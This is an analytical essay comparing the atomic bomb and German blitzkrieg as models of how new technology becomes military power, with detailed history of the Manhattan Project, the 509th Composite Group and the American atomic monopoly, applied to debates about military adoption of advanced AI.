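# Nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg as models of how new technology becomes military power

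## What is being compared?

On 16 July 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and three weeks later it dropped one on Hiroshima. In May and June 1940, Germany had beaten France in six weeks with equipment that was not secret. Both sides had tanks, modern aircraft and radios, and the British and French armored forces were roughly equal to the German ones in size and quality. Unlike the French army, the German army had found a way to use tanks, aircraft and radios together.

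People who ask how a new technology becomes military power often turn to the history of nuclear weapons or of blitzkrieg. The history of the bomb suggests that the invention itself provides nearly all the power, so whoever gets it first is powerful a few weeks later. The fall of France suggests that an invention may be available to all sides, and that the winner is whoever rebuilds an army around it. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use both histories as guides to how AI might change the balance of power, and the two lead to very different advice.

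### Four steps from an idea to military power

An idea becomes military power in four steps. Invention ends with a device that works, such as a bomb that explodes or a tank that can cross a trench. Production means making the device in useful numbers. Fielding means making it usable in operations, with crews, spare parts, communications and a way of getting it to the target. The last step is doctrine and organization. Doctrine is the shared ideas about how to fight that an armed force teaches its members. Organization is the arrangement of units, ranks and careers that lets people act on those ideas. Adoption is the whole process by which an armed force takes up a technology, including changes in training, doctrine and structure.

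The American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich drew up a very similar list in his 1994 National Interest article, *Cavalry to Computer*. His four elements are technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. Systems development roughly matches production and fielding here, and he separates doctrine from organization. He counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and argued that each element is necessary but none is sufficient. In his cases, all the major armed forces acquired the new technology fairly quickly. Those that fell behind had usually failed to develop new ways of operating or new organizations.

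The chain can also break earlier. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study of revolutions in military affairs, distinguishes several kinds of failed or incomplete revolution: the technology exists but the device proves impractical, nobody can turn the device into a viable system, or nobody has a concept for using the system. Britain's aircraft carrier came close to the last of these. Horowitz (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but, because it was the best in the world at using battleships, imagined the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, made the carrier a mobile airfield and got most of the benefit, even though Britain had taken the first three steps.

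### Two claims that could be false

In the nuclear model, whoever makes the invention first gains military power almost at once, because fielding it is easy. In the blitzkrieg model, several countries have the technology, and power goes to whoever reorganizes best around it. Each model is a claim about a particular technology, and a technology might fit neither.

| | Nuclear model | Blitzkrieg model |
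|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The first inventor, whatever the state of its armed forces | The armed force that reorganizes best, which may belong to neither the inventor nor the richest country |
| How soon | Weeks or months after the invention works | Years later, once training, doctrine and units have changed |
| How long the lead lasts | Until a rival makes the same invention | Until rivals copy the reorganization |
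| What to measure | The date and quality of the breakthrough, and how well the inventor guards it | Exercises, new units, training, promotions and purchasing |

The nuclear model fails for a technology if the inventor has a working version for years and its forces fight no better, or if a latecomer with an inferior version gains more from it than the inventor does. The blitzkrieg model fails if a country acquires a new device, changes almost nothing else about its forces, and still gains a large advantage over rivals.

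In the nuclear model, the first country's lead is large but can end suddenly, because if the technology is easy for one country to field, it should be easy for the next. The American atomic monopoly lasted only from July 1945 to August 1949. Horowitz ties first-mover advantage, the gain from having a technology before rivals do, to the speed at which the technology spreads. The faster it spreads, the sooner the first country loses its edge.

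A short military lead can still decide a war. Krepinevich found no prolonged monopolies in the military revolutions of the previous two centuries. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with Germany's methods of armored warfare within a few years, but France was defeated before it could. Whether a war happens during the lead may therefore matter more than how long the lead lasts.

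It is also hard to measure who is ahead. An observer who counted tanks in April 1940 would have learned little about what was coming in May. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. This seems to me a bigger problem for the nuclear model, which requires someone to know who is ahead in the laboratory.

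Reorganization is easier to observe from public sources. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks that stand in the way of the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. An observer who favors the blitzkrieg model would pay more attention to bottlenecks like these than to which company released the best AI system last month.

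### Why the choice matters for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though some definitions are much stricter.

If AI follows the nuclear model, the outcome depends on which frontier AI company, in which country, first trains a sufficiently capable system. A government's main jobs are then to help that company get there and to keep the result from leaking. Under the blitzkrieg model, several countries will have good enough AI systems, and the outcome depends on how well their armed forces buy them, teach officers to use them and practice with them in exercises. A government that wrongly trusts the blitzkrieg model could reorganize its forces very well around the second-best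 technology and lose. If it wrongly trusts the nuclear model, it could invent the technology first but fall behind its rivals in using it, as the British navy did with the carrier. Horowitz saw this risk for the United States in 2018.

The nuclear model has prominent supporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which sufficiently advanced AI yields novel weapons of mass destruction, defenses against other countries' nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that might disable a rival's ability to retaliate. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) allows for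 both a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn the nuclear balance and a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which one state can subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence survives.

This way of thinking has reached government. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese army's newspaper, cites the recommendation as a sign that Washington treats advanced AI as a strategic imperative. In February 2025 U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear analogy has become the dominant one and is misdirecting policy.

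The American government started and ran the atomic bomb project and controlled the result, whereas private companies build the frontier AI models. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers this difference important enough to call the two undertakings "polar opposites". Gibbons points out that the heads of the AI companies make the consequential decisions about releasing their models. So even if the nuclear model is right about the technology, a state must still get the invention from a company and put it into military hands.

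That transfer has begun. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the US military's Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Supporters of the nuclear model can cite this as a case of a commercial AI model being used in a real operation. Supporters of the blitzkrieg model can answer that the Pentagon had years to prepare, because its Project Maven, from which Palantir's platform grew, was already under way when Horowitz wrote in 2018.

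### Schneider and Horowitz on a "Manhattan Project-type moment"

On 26 February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, interviewed Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, and Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose 2018 article appears above. Horowitz had since worked on emerging capabilities in the Biden administration's Pentagon. Schneider released the episode two days later as *Trump's Pivot to Putin, AGI + The Future of Warfare*. In the transcript, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says corporate leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alex Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, talk about AGI as a "Manhattan Project-type moment" after which war will never be the same. He asked Horowitz what he thought of this view.

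Horowitz, who calls himself historically very bullish on military AI, found two questionable assumptions in the idea. The first is that a country either has AGI or lacks it, and that capabilities jump on the day it arrives. Capabilities might instead keep growing with no single moment of arrival. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same thing as adoption by a government, which he thinks the history of military innovation contradicts. He worried that American companies would lead in breakthroughs while the American government lagged in using them, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. He said that during his time in office, the Pentagon had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move about 0.05 percent of the defense budget to the first round of Replicator, a program to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems.

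Schneider then asked which test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or the next nuclear weapon. Horowitz rejected the question. He said AI is a general-purpose technology, "not a specific widget", and that, like electricity, it affects national power directly, through military uses, and indirectly, through economic growth that pays for armed forces. He left open whether the security benefits rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is. If they rise smoothly, a small lead in the laboratory gives little advantage and adoption matters most. If they jump at some level of capability, the nuclear model could still apply, even without a moment that everyone agrees to call AGI.

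The exchange is a one-sided test of the nuclear model because nobody really defended it. Schneider was relaying the view, and he said that Amodei's framework did not address the difficulties of either the science or the adoption. He wanted to see new materials in actual weapons first. Horowitz conceded more. He said that if AGI amounted to 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it could produce materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for directed-energy weapons, or sensors for finding submarines, though nobody can know beforehand which would come when.

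A committed defender would probably have attacked the second assumption. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as more than a new weapon because it could speed up all later military innovation. If AI can help design a weapon, run the factory and draft the doctrine, then the delay between breakthrough and adoption shrinks, and past delays become a poorer guide. This is a serious reply to Horowitz, but only a partial one, because adoption also takes political work, such as forty briefings to Congress, which is not an engineering problem.

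They also discussed how long a lead might last and whether China would attack the United States to stop it reaching AGI. Horowitz thought an attack very unlikely. An attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that second place is worth nothing, and that it could see its rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when. Schneider brought up the Chinese company DeepSeek and suggested that the gap between leader and follower was now more like three months than the three years he gave for the hydrogen bomb. That was an offhand estimate about AI models, and it doesn't include the time either country's armed forces would need to start using them.

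Horowitz also called the definition of AGI a moving target, since people tend to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. An announcement that a laboratory has reached AGI would therefore do little to show which of the two models fits better. Evidence of what new things a military can do with the system, and how much it had to change to do them, could settle the question.

### What the names leave out

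"Blitzkrieg", or lightning war, is largely an outsiders' label for what the German army did. Foreign journalists popularized it, and the army had no official doctrine of that name. Horowitz carefully refers to the innovation "now known as blitzkrieg". Krepinevich notes that only the war itself convinced the world's major armies of the concept's value, and that much of the German army needed convincing too. The blitzkrieg model does not depend on Germany having had a finished plan.

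The pairing is also uneven, because the bomb is a device and blitzkrieg is a way of fighting. The bomb should be compared with the tank, and blitzkrieg with whatever armed forces learned to do with nuclear weapons. Compared this way, the two histories look more alike. Krepinevich estimates that nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the doctrine and organizations that went with them took roughly fifteen years to emerge, against about twenty for the interwar changes that produced the panzer division. The famous three weeks cover only the interval between the bomb's first test and its first use. American scientists and factories had been at work for years before the test, and the aircrews had been training for months.

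## How was the atomic bomb fielded so quickly?

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb, officially began on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service. The Trinity test in New Mexico took place almost three years later, on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

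Most of the dates in this table come from *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985), the US Army's official history of the project, and *The First Atomic Bomb Mission* (Dvorak, 2013).

| Date | Making the bomb | Preparing to use it |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 1943 | First scientists move to Los Alamos | Navy Captain William Parsons takes over ordnance work; the air force picks the B-29 bomber |
| February to March 1944 | Oppenheimer begins planning a full test | First drops of full-size dummy bombs; Groves and the air force divide up the work |
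| July to September 1944 | Los Alamos abandons one of its designs | A special bomber unit starts to gather in Utah |
| December 1944 | Implosion tests still disappoint | The air force formally activates the unit as the 509th Composite Group |
| February 1945 | Los Alamos settles both bomb designs | Groves chooses the Pacific island of Tinian as the base |
| May to July 1945 | Rehearsal with 100 tons of ordinary explosive, then Trinity | The 509th moves to Tinian and flies practice raids |

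Trinity tested only the implosion bomb, one of the two kinds that the United States dropped. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical, meaning that it can sustain a chain reaction. The other kind, a gun-type bomb, fires one piece of uranium into another so that together they reach critical mass, the amount needed for such a reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos had hoped to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb too, but they gave up in July 1944 because plutonium from the project's reactors would contain an isotope whose stray neutrons would start the reaction too early. Plutonium therefore had to be used in an implosion bomb, and nobody could be sure that would work without a full test.

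The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type uranium weapon, and Los Alamos had never exploded one before the raid. In August 1944 Groves had told the Army's chief of staff that if implosion failed, the first gun bomb would not be ready until 1 August 1945, a forecast that proved right almost to the day. The date of the raid therefore depended much more on the supply of uranium, and finally on the weather, than on the Trinity test. The interval from test to use applies only to the plutonium bomb, which was dropped 24 days after Trinity.

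### Where the money went

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion at the prices of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes $1.188 billion of this to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford, Washington, where it made plutonium. Los Alamos cost $74 million, or 4 percent of the total. Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents by 1945 and Los Alamos 6,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*.

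Nearly three quarters of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on plant, which the historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. He concludes from the cost figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He thinks German scientists were not too far behind in understanding the bomb, but Germany never came close to turning that knowledge into an industrial program.

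This also helps to explain why so little time passed between test and use. An army can usually test one tank before building the factory, but the Manhattan Project had to build the factory first, because only Hanford could supply enough plutonium for a test. The project had therefore solved most of its production problem by the time the bomb worked. On 1 August it had enough material for only two more bombs, but output was rising steeply, and by mid-August Groves was holding back the material for a third.

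### Preparing the aircraft and the crews

Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter in August 1939 that a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (Craven and Cate, 1953), the air force's official history, suggests that he was thinking of a ship or a hidden land mine. By 1943 the designers were planning an aerial bomb, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, both of their designs were too big for the standard American heavy bombers, the B-17 and the B-24. The B-29, a new long-range bomber, could carry them. When Groves suggested the British Lancaster as a fallback, Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, insisted on an American aircraft and promised to find the B-29s.

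The program to convert B-29s to carry the bomb was code-named Silverplate. Craven and Cate call the changes to the aircraft "substantial but not radical", because Los Alamos shaped the bomb to fit the plane. The first batch of fifteen modified bombers began to arrive in October 1944, but test flights soon exposed weaknesses. B-29s were scarce and lower-ranking officers were reluctant to hand over replacements, so Groves appealed to Arnold, who told him he could have as many as he needed. A much better second batch arrived in the spring of 1945.

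The bombs also had to fall predictably from above 30,000 feet and explode at the right height. The first trial, with a scale model in August 1943, went badly. Full-size drops began in February 1944, and Fat Man, the implosion bomb, was seriously unstable in the air until engineers changed its tail. Later tests covered fuses, release mechanisms and bombardiers' aiming tables. In one, a dummy bomb dropped early because someone had miswired a circuit. Major Clyde Shields, who led the test crews, flew 110 of the test drops himself. His section made 32 drops in July 1945.

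Colonel Paul Tibbets, an experienced bomber pilot, began assembling the combat unit in September 1944 at Wendover, an isolated base in Utah. It became the 509th Composite Group on 17 December. Its core was an ordinary B-29 squadron already well into its training, and its authorized strength was 225 officers and 1,542 men. For secrecy, the air force gave the group its own transport aircraft, maintenance units and military police, and only Tibbets knew what they were training for.

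Parsons led Project Alberta, the team that took the bombs from the laboratory to the bomb bay. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts 51 members who went to Tinian to assemble and check the weapons. At least a third of the project's people on the island were civilian scientists, according to *We all aged ten years until the plane cleared the island* (2012).

Tinian was already being turned into an enormous B-29 base. Parsons's operations officer, Frederick Ashworth, compared it with Guam in February 1945 and found that it was 125 miles closer to Japan and had a less crowded port. Navy construction crews were working on the special buildings by the end of the month. Groves also wanted a site on Iwo Jima where crews could move a bomb to another aircraft in an emergency. It was due on 1 July, but an inspector found that day that almost nothing had been done.

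From 20 to 29 July the 509th rehearsed over Japan. Its crews flew 38 sorties, with only one abort, and dropped "pumpkins", 10,000-pound conventional bombs that fell much as Fat Man would. The raids taught the crews the route and the tactics, and were also meant to accustom the Japanese to small groups of high-flying B-29s. By August many people in Hiroshima had stopped worrying about these groups.

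### The weeks after Trinity

A cruiser carrying much of the Hiroshima bomb left San Francisco a few hours after the Trinity test and reached Tinian on 26 July. Transport planes brought the rest by 29 July. Groves later said the bomb could have been ready on 31 July. Bad weather delayed the mission until 6 August, when Tibbets flew to Hiroshima and back without serious trouble.

The Nagasaki raid nearly failed. Despite the bomb's power, its delivery still depended on the weather, working pumps and a nearby friendly runway. Because bad weather was forecast, the assembly teams had to finish the bomb two days early. A faulty pump left 600 gallons of fuel unusable, but the commander on Tinian decided to go ahead. The bomber lost about 40 minutes waiting for an observation plane that it never met. The crew made three runs over their first target, Kokura, without seeing the aiming point, then flew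 to Nagasaki with only enough fuel for one attempt. They made most of that run by radar, against orders, until the bombardier found a gap in the clouds. They landed on Okinawa with a few gallons left.

### Why the air force had to change so little

The United States was already destroying Japanese cities from the air, in a B-29 firebombing campaign that had begun in March 1945 (Naval History and Heritage Command, *H-052-1*). The air force had the crews, bases and weather forecasters, and it had practice attacking whole urban areas. Craven and Cate write that the atomic bomb, despite its horrible power, "was another bomb", delivered much as hundreds of thousands had been before it.

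The atomic bombs did damage comparable to that of incendiary raids. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles and, by the postwar American survey's estimate, killed 70,000 to 80,000 people, slightly fewer than died in the Tokyo fire raid of 9–10 March. The Nagasaki bomb destroyed 1.45 square miles, about half the average for an incendiary attack. The big difference was in the number of aircraft required. On 7 August the air force sent 131 bombers against a single Japanese target. An atomic raid needed one bomber with one bomb, plus a handful of aircraft to check the weather, take measurements and serve as a spare.

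Because one aircraft was enough, the air force did not have to retrain its other bomber crews or teach thousands of officers a new way of fighting. Most of them did not know the weapon existed. The 509th needed some new skills, such as the sharp turn that took the bomber away from the blast, but a few crews could learn them in months. A tank division's effect, by contrast, depends on many units learning to work together.

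The only real departure from normal practice was in the chain of command. Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, assigned Groves to plan the targets, which would normally have been the job of the commanders in the Pacific, and the president made the final decision to use the bomb. Craven and Cate describe the channels as highly irregular and little understood on Tinian. This wartime workaround served one secret unit and left the rest of the air force unchanged. Permanent organizations such as Strategic Air Command came later.

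Weak Japanese air defense made the small raid possible. The 509th's bombers had only tail guns, and orders kept all other American aircraft at least fifty miles from Hiroshima. The crews saw no enemy planes and met only about twenty bursts of very inaccurate anti-aircraft fire. Against a country that could reliably shoot down lone bombers, the air force would probably have needed escorts, decoys or many more bombs, and much more reorganization to use them.

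### Was fielding "nearly trivial"?

Fielding the bomb was nearly trivial in the weeks after Trinity, when the remaining work was mostly shipping, assembly, final tests and waiting for clear skies. Earlier preparations were also small compared with the rest of the project. Brookings puts the cost of Silverplate, including the training of the 509th and support on Tinian, at $76 million in 1996 dollars. That added roughly a third of one percent to the Manhattan Project's cost of about $21.6 billion on the same basis. The 509th had an authorized strength of under 1,800 people, while Wellerstein gives a figure of around 130,000 for the whole project.

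Preparations to use the bomb began long before it was built. Parsons's ordnance work started 25 months before Trinity, and full-size drop tests began 17 months before. The 509th took almost eleven months to go from its first assembly at Wendover to readiness on Tinian. If the air force had waited for a successful test before starting, the same schedule would have put the first raid in the middle of 1946. Groves would surely have found ways to shorten that schedule, but not to the three weeks that separated Trinity from Hiroshima. The United States could start early because it was confident enough in the physics to pay for developing the bomb and preparing to deliver it at the same time.

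Dvorak reports that the government's official account of the bomb, released three days after Nagasaki, left out the ordnance program for security reasons. Oppenheimer had objected to the draft because the ordnance division had the "all-important and difficult job of making a weapon of this thing". Dvorak is the son-in-law of an officer who commanded the test unit, so he has a reason to want its work remembered, but Oppenheimer's complaint supports his account.

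The low cost of Silverplate also excludes the development of the B-29 and probably the price of the aircraft themselves. Wellerstein estimates that producing all 3,970 B-29s cost about $2.5 billion, more than the whole Manhattan Project. He got this rough figure by multiplying the number built by a unit price from Wikipedia. It excludes research and development, so the full cost was probably higher. But the United States did not buy this fleet for the atomic bomb, and nearly all of it did other work, so it would be wrong to count the entire sum as part of the bomb's cost.

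Even in 1945, however, the state of the inventor's armed forces mattered, and the nuclear model overstates the case if it implies otherwise. The United States gained so much while changing so little because it already had a bomber with enough range and lift to carry the weapon, and had captured islands within that bomber's range of Japan. A country with the same bomb but neither of these would have had to wait much longer to use it.

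## What did the American atomic monopoly achieve?

The American atomic monopoly lasted a little over 49 months, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Before it began, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) predicted that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly improve the chances of world peace. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded Berlin, but it did not attack Western Europe.

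### A very small stockpile

Published counts of the early stockpile differ. The totals here are the official ones from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column gives the higher figures from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

| Year | Official total | Built that year (official) | NRDC total |
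|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

Even the official totals probably overstate how many bombs the United States could have used at short notice. On 3 April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian successor to the Manhattan Project, told President Truman that there were very few bombs and that none was assembled. The written report left the number blank, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, supplied it aloud, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, *Atomic Shield*. In *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950*, the historian David Alan Rosenberg (1982) thinks there were probably enough parts for seven bombs. The official total for 1947 may therefore include bombs that lacked some component.

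There were shortages at nearly every stage of production. Most of the uranium came from one mine in the Belgian Congo, whose accessible ore was running out. At Hanford, heavy wartime use had distorted the graphite inside the three plutonium reactors. The Army had shut one down in 1946 and was running the other two at reduced power to make them last. The chemical process for extracting plutonium threw away the leftover uranium. A temporary workshop in Ohio made the initiators, the small neutron sources that start the chain reaction, and could supply only a few. The civilian teams that had assembled the wartime bombs had broken up, and their military replacements were still in training.

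The industry built by the Manhattan Project was enough to win one war quickly but could not keep going in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission gave priority to weapons, added shifts and repaired the plants. Tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved designs that used scarce fissile material more efficiently, and output rose from four bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949.

Very few Americans knew any of these numbers. Truman asked Lilienthal to keep one completed memorandum in the commission's files because it was too sensitive for the White House. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy may have hidden American weakness from Moscow, but it also made it hard for American officials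 to judge how much they could safely demand.

### How the monopoly ended

American guesses about how long the monopoly would last ranged from a few years to forever. According to the defense website War on the Rocks, Groves predicted 20 years because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the work, while Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb. Scientists were less confident that the monopoly would last. Time's *International Heads Up* quotes a forecast, made soon after Hiroshima, that other countries could have bombs in two to five years.

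Intelligence analysts' early forecast of the first Soviet bomb was fairly close, but their later forecasts were less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was remotely possible but mid-1953 most probable. Analysts repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents, they did so again on 20 September, when American scientists already had fallout from the test in their laboratories.

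Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore, and prewar surveys showed little of it in the Soviet Union. The analysts did not know that Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals. But they had a strong clue in January 1947, when a source reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. The obvious use for that much calcium was to separate uranium metal from ore, and it was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that a program of that size was impossible because their geological figures showed too little ore to supply it.

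According to Burr, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device followed it closely. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought this had saved about a year. German specialists were making uranium metal at a plant near Moscow by 1946. Steury probably overrates German expertise when he writes that Werner Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb, since Germany never came close to the industrial effort required.

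The Soviet bomb was mostly the product of Soviet industry. Stolen drawings are of little use without mines, reactors and separation plants, which the Soviet Union built in four years despite the devastation of the war. Espionage and captured uranium may have saved some of the same time, so their savings can't simply be added together. If the two together saved two or three years, an unaided Soviet program would have tested its bomb in 1951 or 1952, well within the range that American analysts had given in 1946.

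The United States had only just put a system in place to detect the Soviet test. The Army gave its air force the job in September 1947, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. This was the network's 112th alert; natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. More flights by American and British aircraft, along with rainwater that the US Navy had been collecting, gave chemists enough material to identify a plutonium bomb and date the explosion to late August. Some senior officials still "did not want to believe" that the monopoly was over, according to West Point's Modern War Institute. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviet government had hoped to keep the test secret, partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their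 program.

### Eastern Europe, the Baruch Plan and Berlin

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important, and the conference ended without agreement. By February 1948 communists had taken control of Poland, Romania, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops had been in most of the region since the end of the war, and American leaders never threatened to use the bomb to get them out.

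Iran is sometimes cited as a success for atomic diplomacy, because Soviet troops left the country in the spring of 1946 under American pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

The United States also offered to give up the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed moving from an American monopoly to international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman as his negotiator, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would run or supervise all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved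 the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

The monopoly may have made this agreement harder to reach. Under the American timetable, Stalin would have had to accept foreign inspectors and stop his own program while only the United States had bombs and knew how to make them. The American government saw little reason to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

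In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain in July, and newspapers described them as atomic bombers, though none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. The blockade continued for another ten months, while an airlift supplied the city and a Western embargo hurt the Soviet zone. The airlift and the embargo seem to explain the end of the blockade better than the bombers do. Soviet forces avoided shooting down the transport planes, which would have risked war, but they might have held back even without the B-29s.

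### The Harmon report

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. This secret report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, is dated 12 May 1949, the day the Berlin blockade ended. A committee of six, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, studied the first phase of a war plan called TROJAN, in which American bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. Rosenberg later put the number of bombs in the plan at 133.

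The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Oil refining would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would soon run short. But the industrial losses would not be permanent. The attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control, and most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight. It also would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran out.

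For these estimates, Harmon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target area, with an average accuracy of about 3,000 feet. Their instructions excluded the question of whether the bombers could get through, which the Joint Chiefs were studying separately. In a real war the damage would probably have been smaller. The Joint Chiefs accepted the findings in general, but added that some industries would suffer much more than the average and that the psychological conclusions were only informed opinion.

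The committee had good reason to doubt that bombing alone would break the Soviet Union, which had lost around 27 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting. It nevertheless called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting shock and serious damage on the Soviet war economy, and recommended every reasonable effort to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. It saw the atomic offensive as a valuable start to a long war in which the Allies would still need armies, navies and conventional bombing.

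### Why did the bomb buy so little?

The simplest explanation is that the United States had too few bombs and could not reliably deliver them. Rosenberg found that only 23 of the modified B-29s were operational at the end of 1946. They needed bases near the Soviet Union, and their crews were poorly prepared. Stalin did not know all of this, but Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence figures on American production, so Moscow could probably tell that the stockpile was small.

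Scarcity is probably not the whole explanation, since nuclear threats should then have worked much better once arsenals grew. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from an opponent, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking disputed territory, and that using them would do the attacker too much harm for most threats to be believable. Their evidence covers far more than the monopoly years, and states choose when to make threats, so it cannot settle what Truman might have achieved had he been bolder. But it makes it less likely that a few hundred more bombs would have forced the Soviet army out of Poland.

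Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb. In July 1948 he told advisers that it was not a normal military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. A first strike would have horrified many Americans and allies, and Soviet troops could have responded by occupying Western Europe. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States did not use or threaten force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Restraint is part of the answer, though in September 1948 the National Security Council told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and left the decision to the president.

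Holloway puts more weight on Soviet resolve. He argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. In September 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He had already ordered a crash program to build his own, so he took them more seriously than he admitted. Still, the Harmon committee later reached much the same conclusion about the bombs the United States then had.

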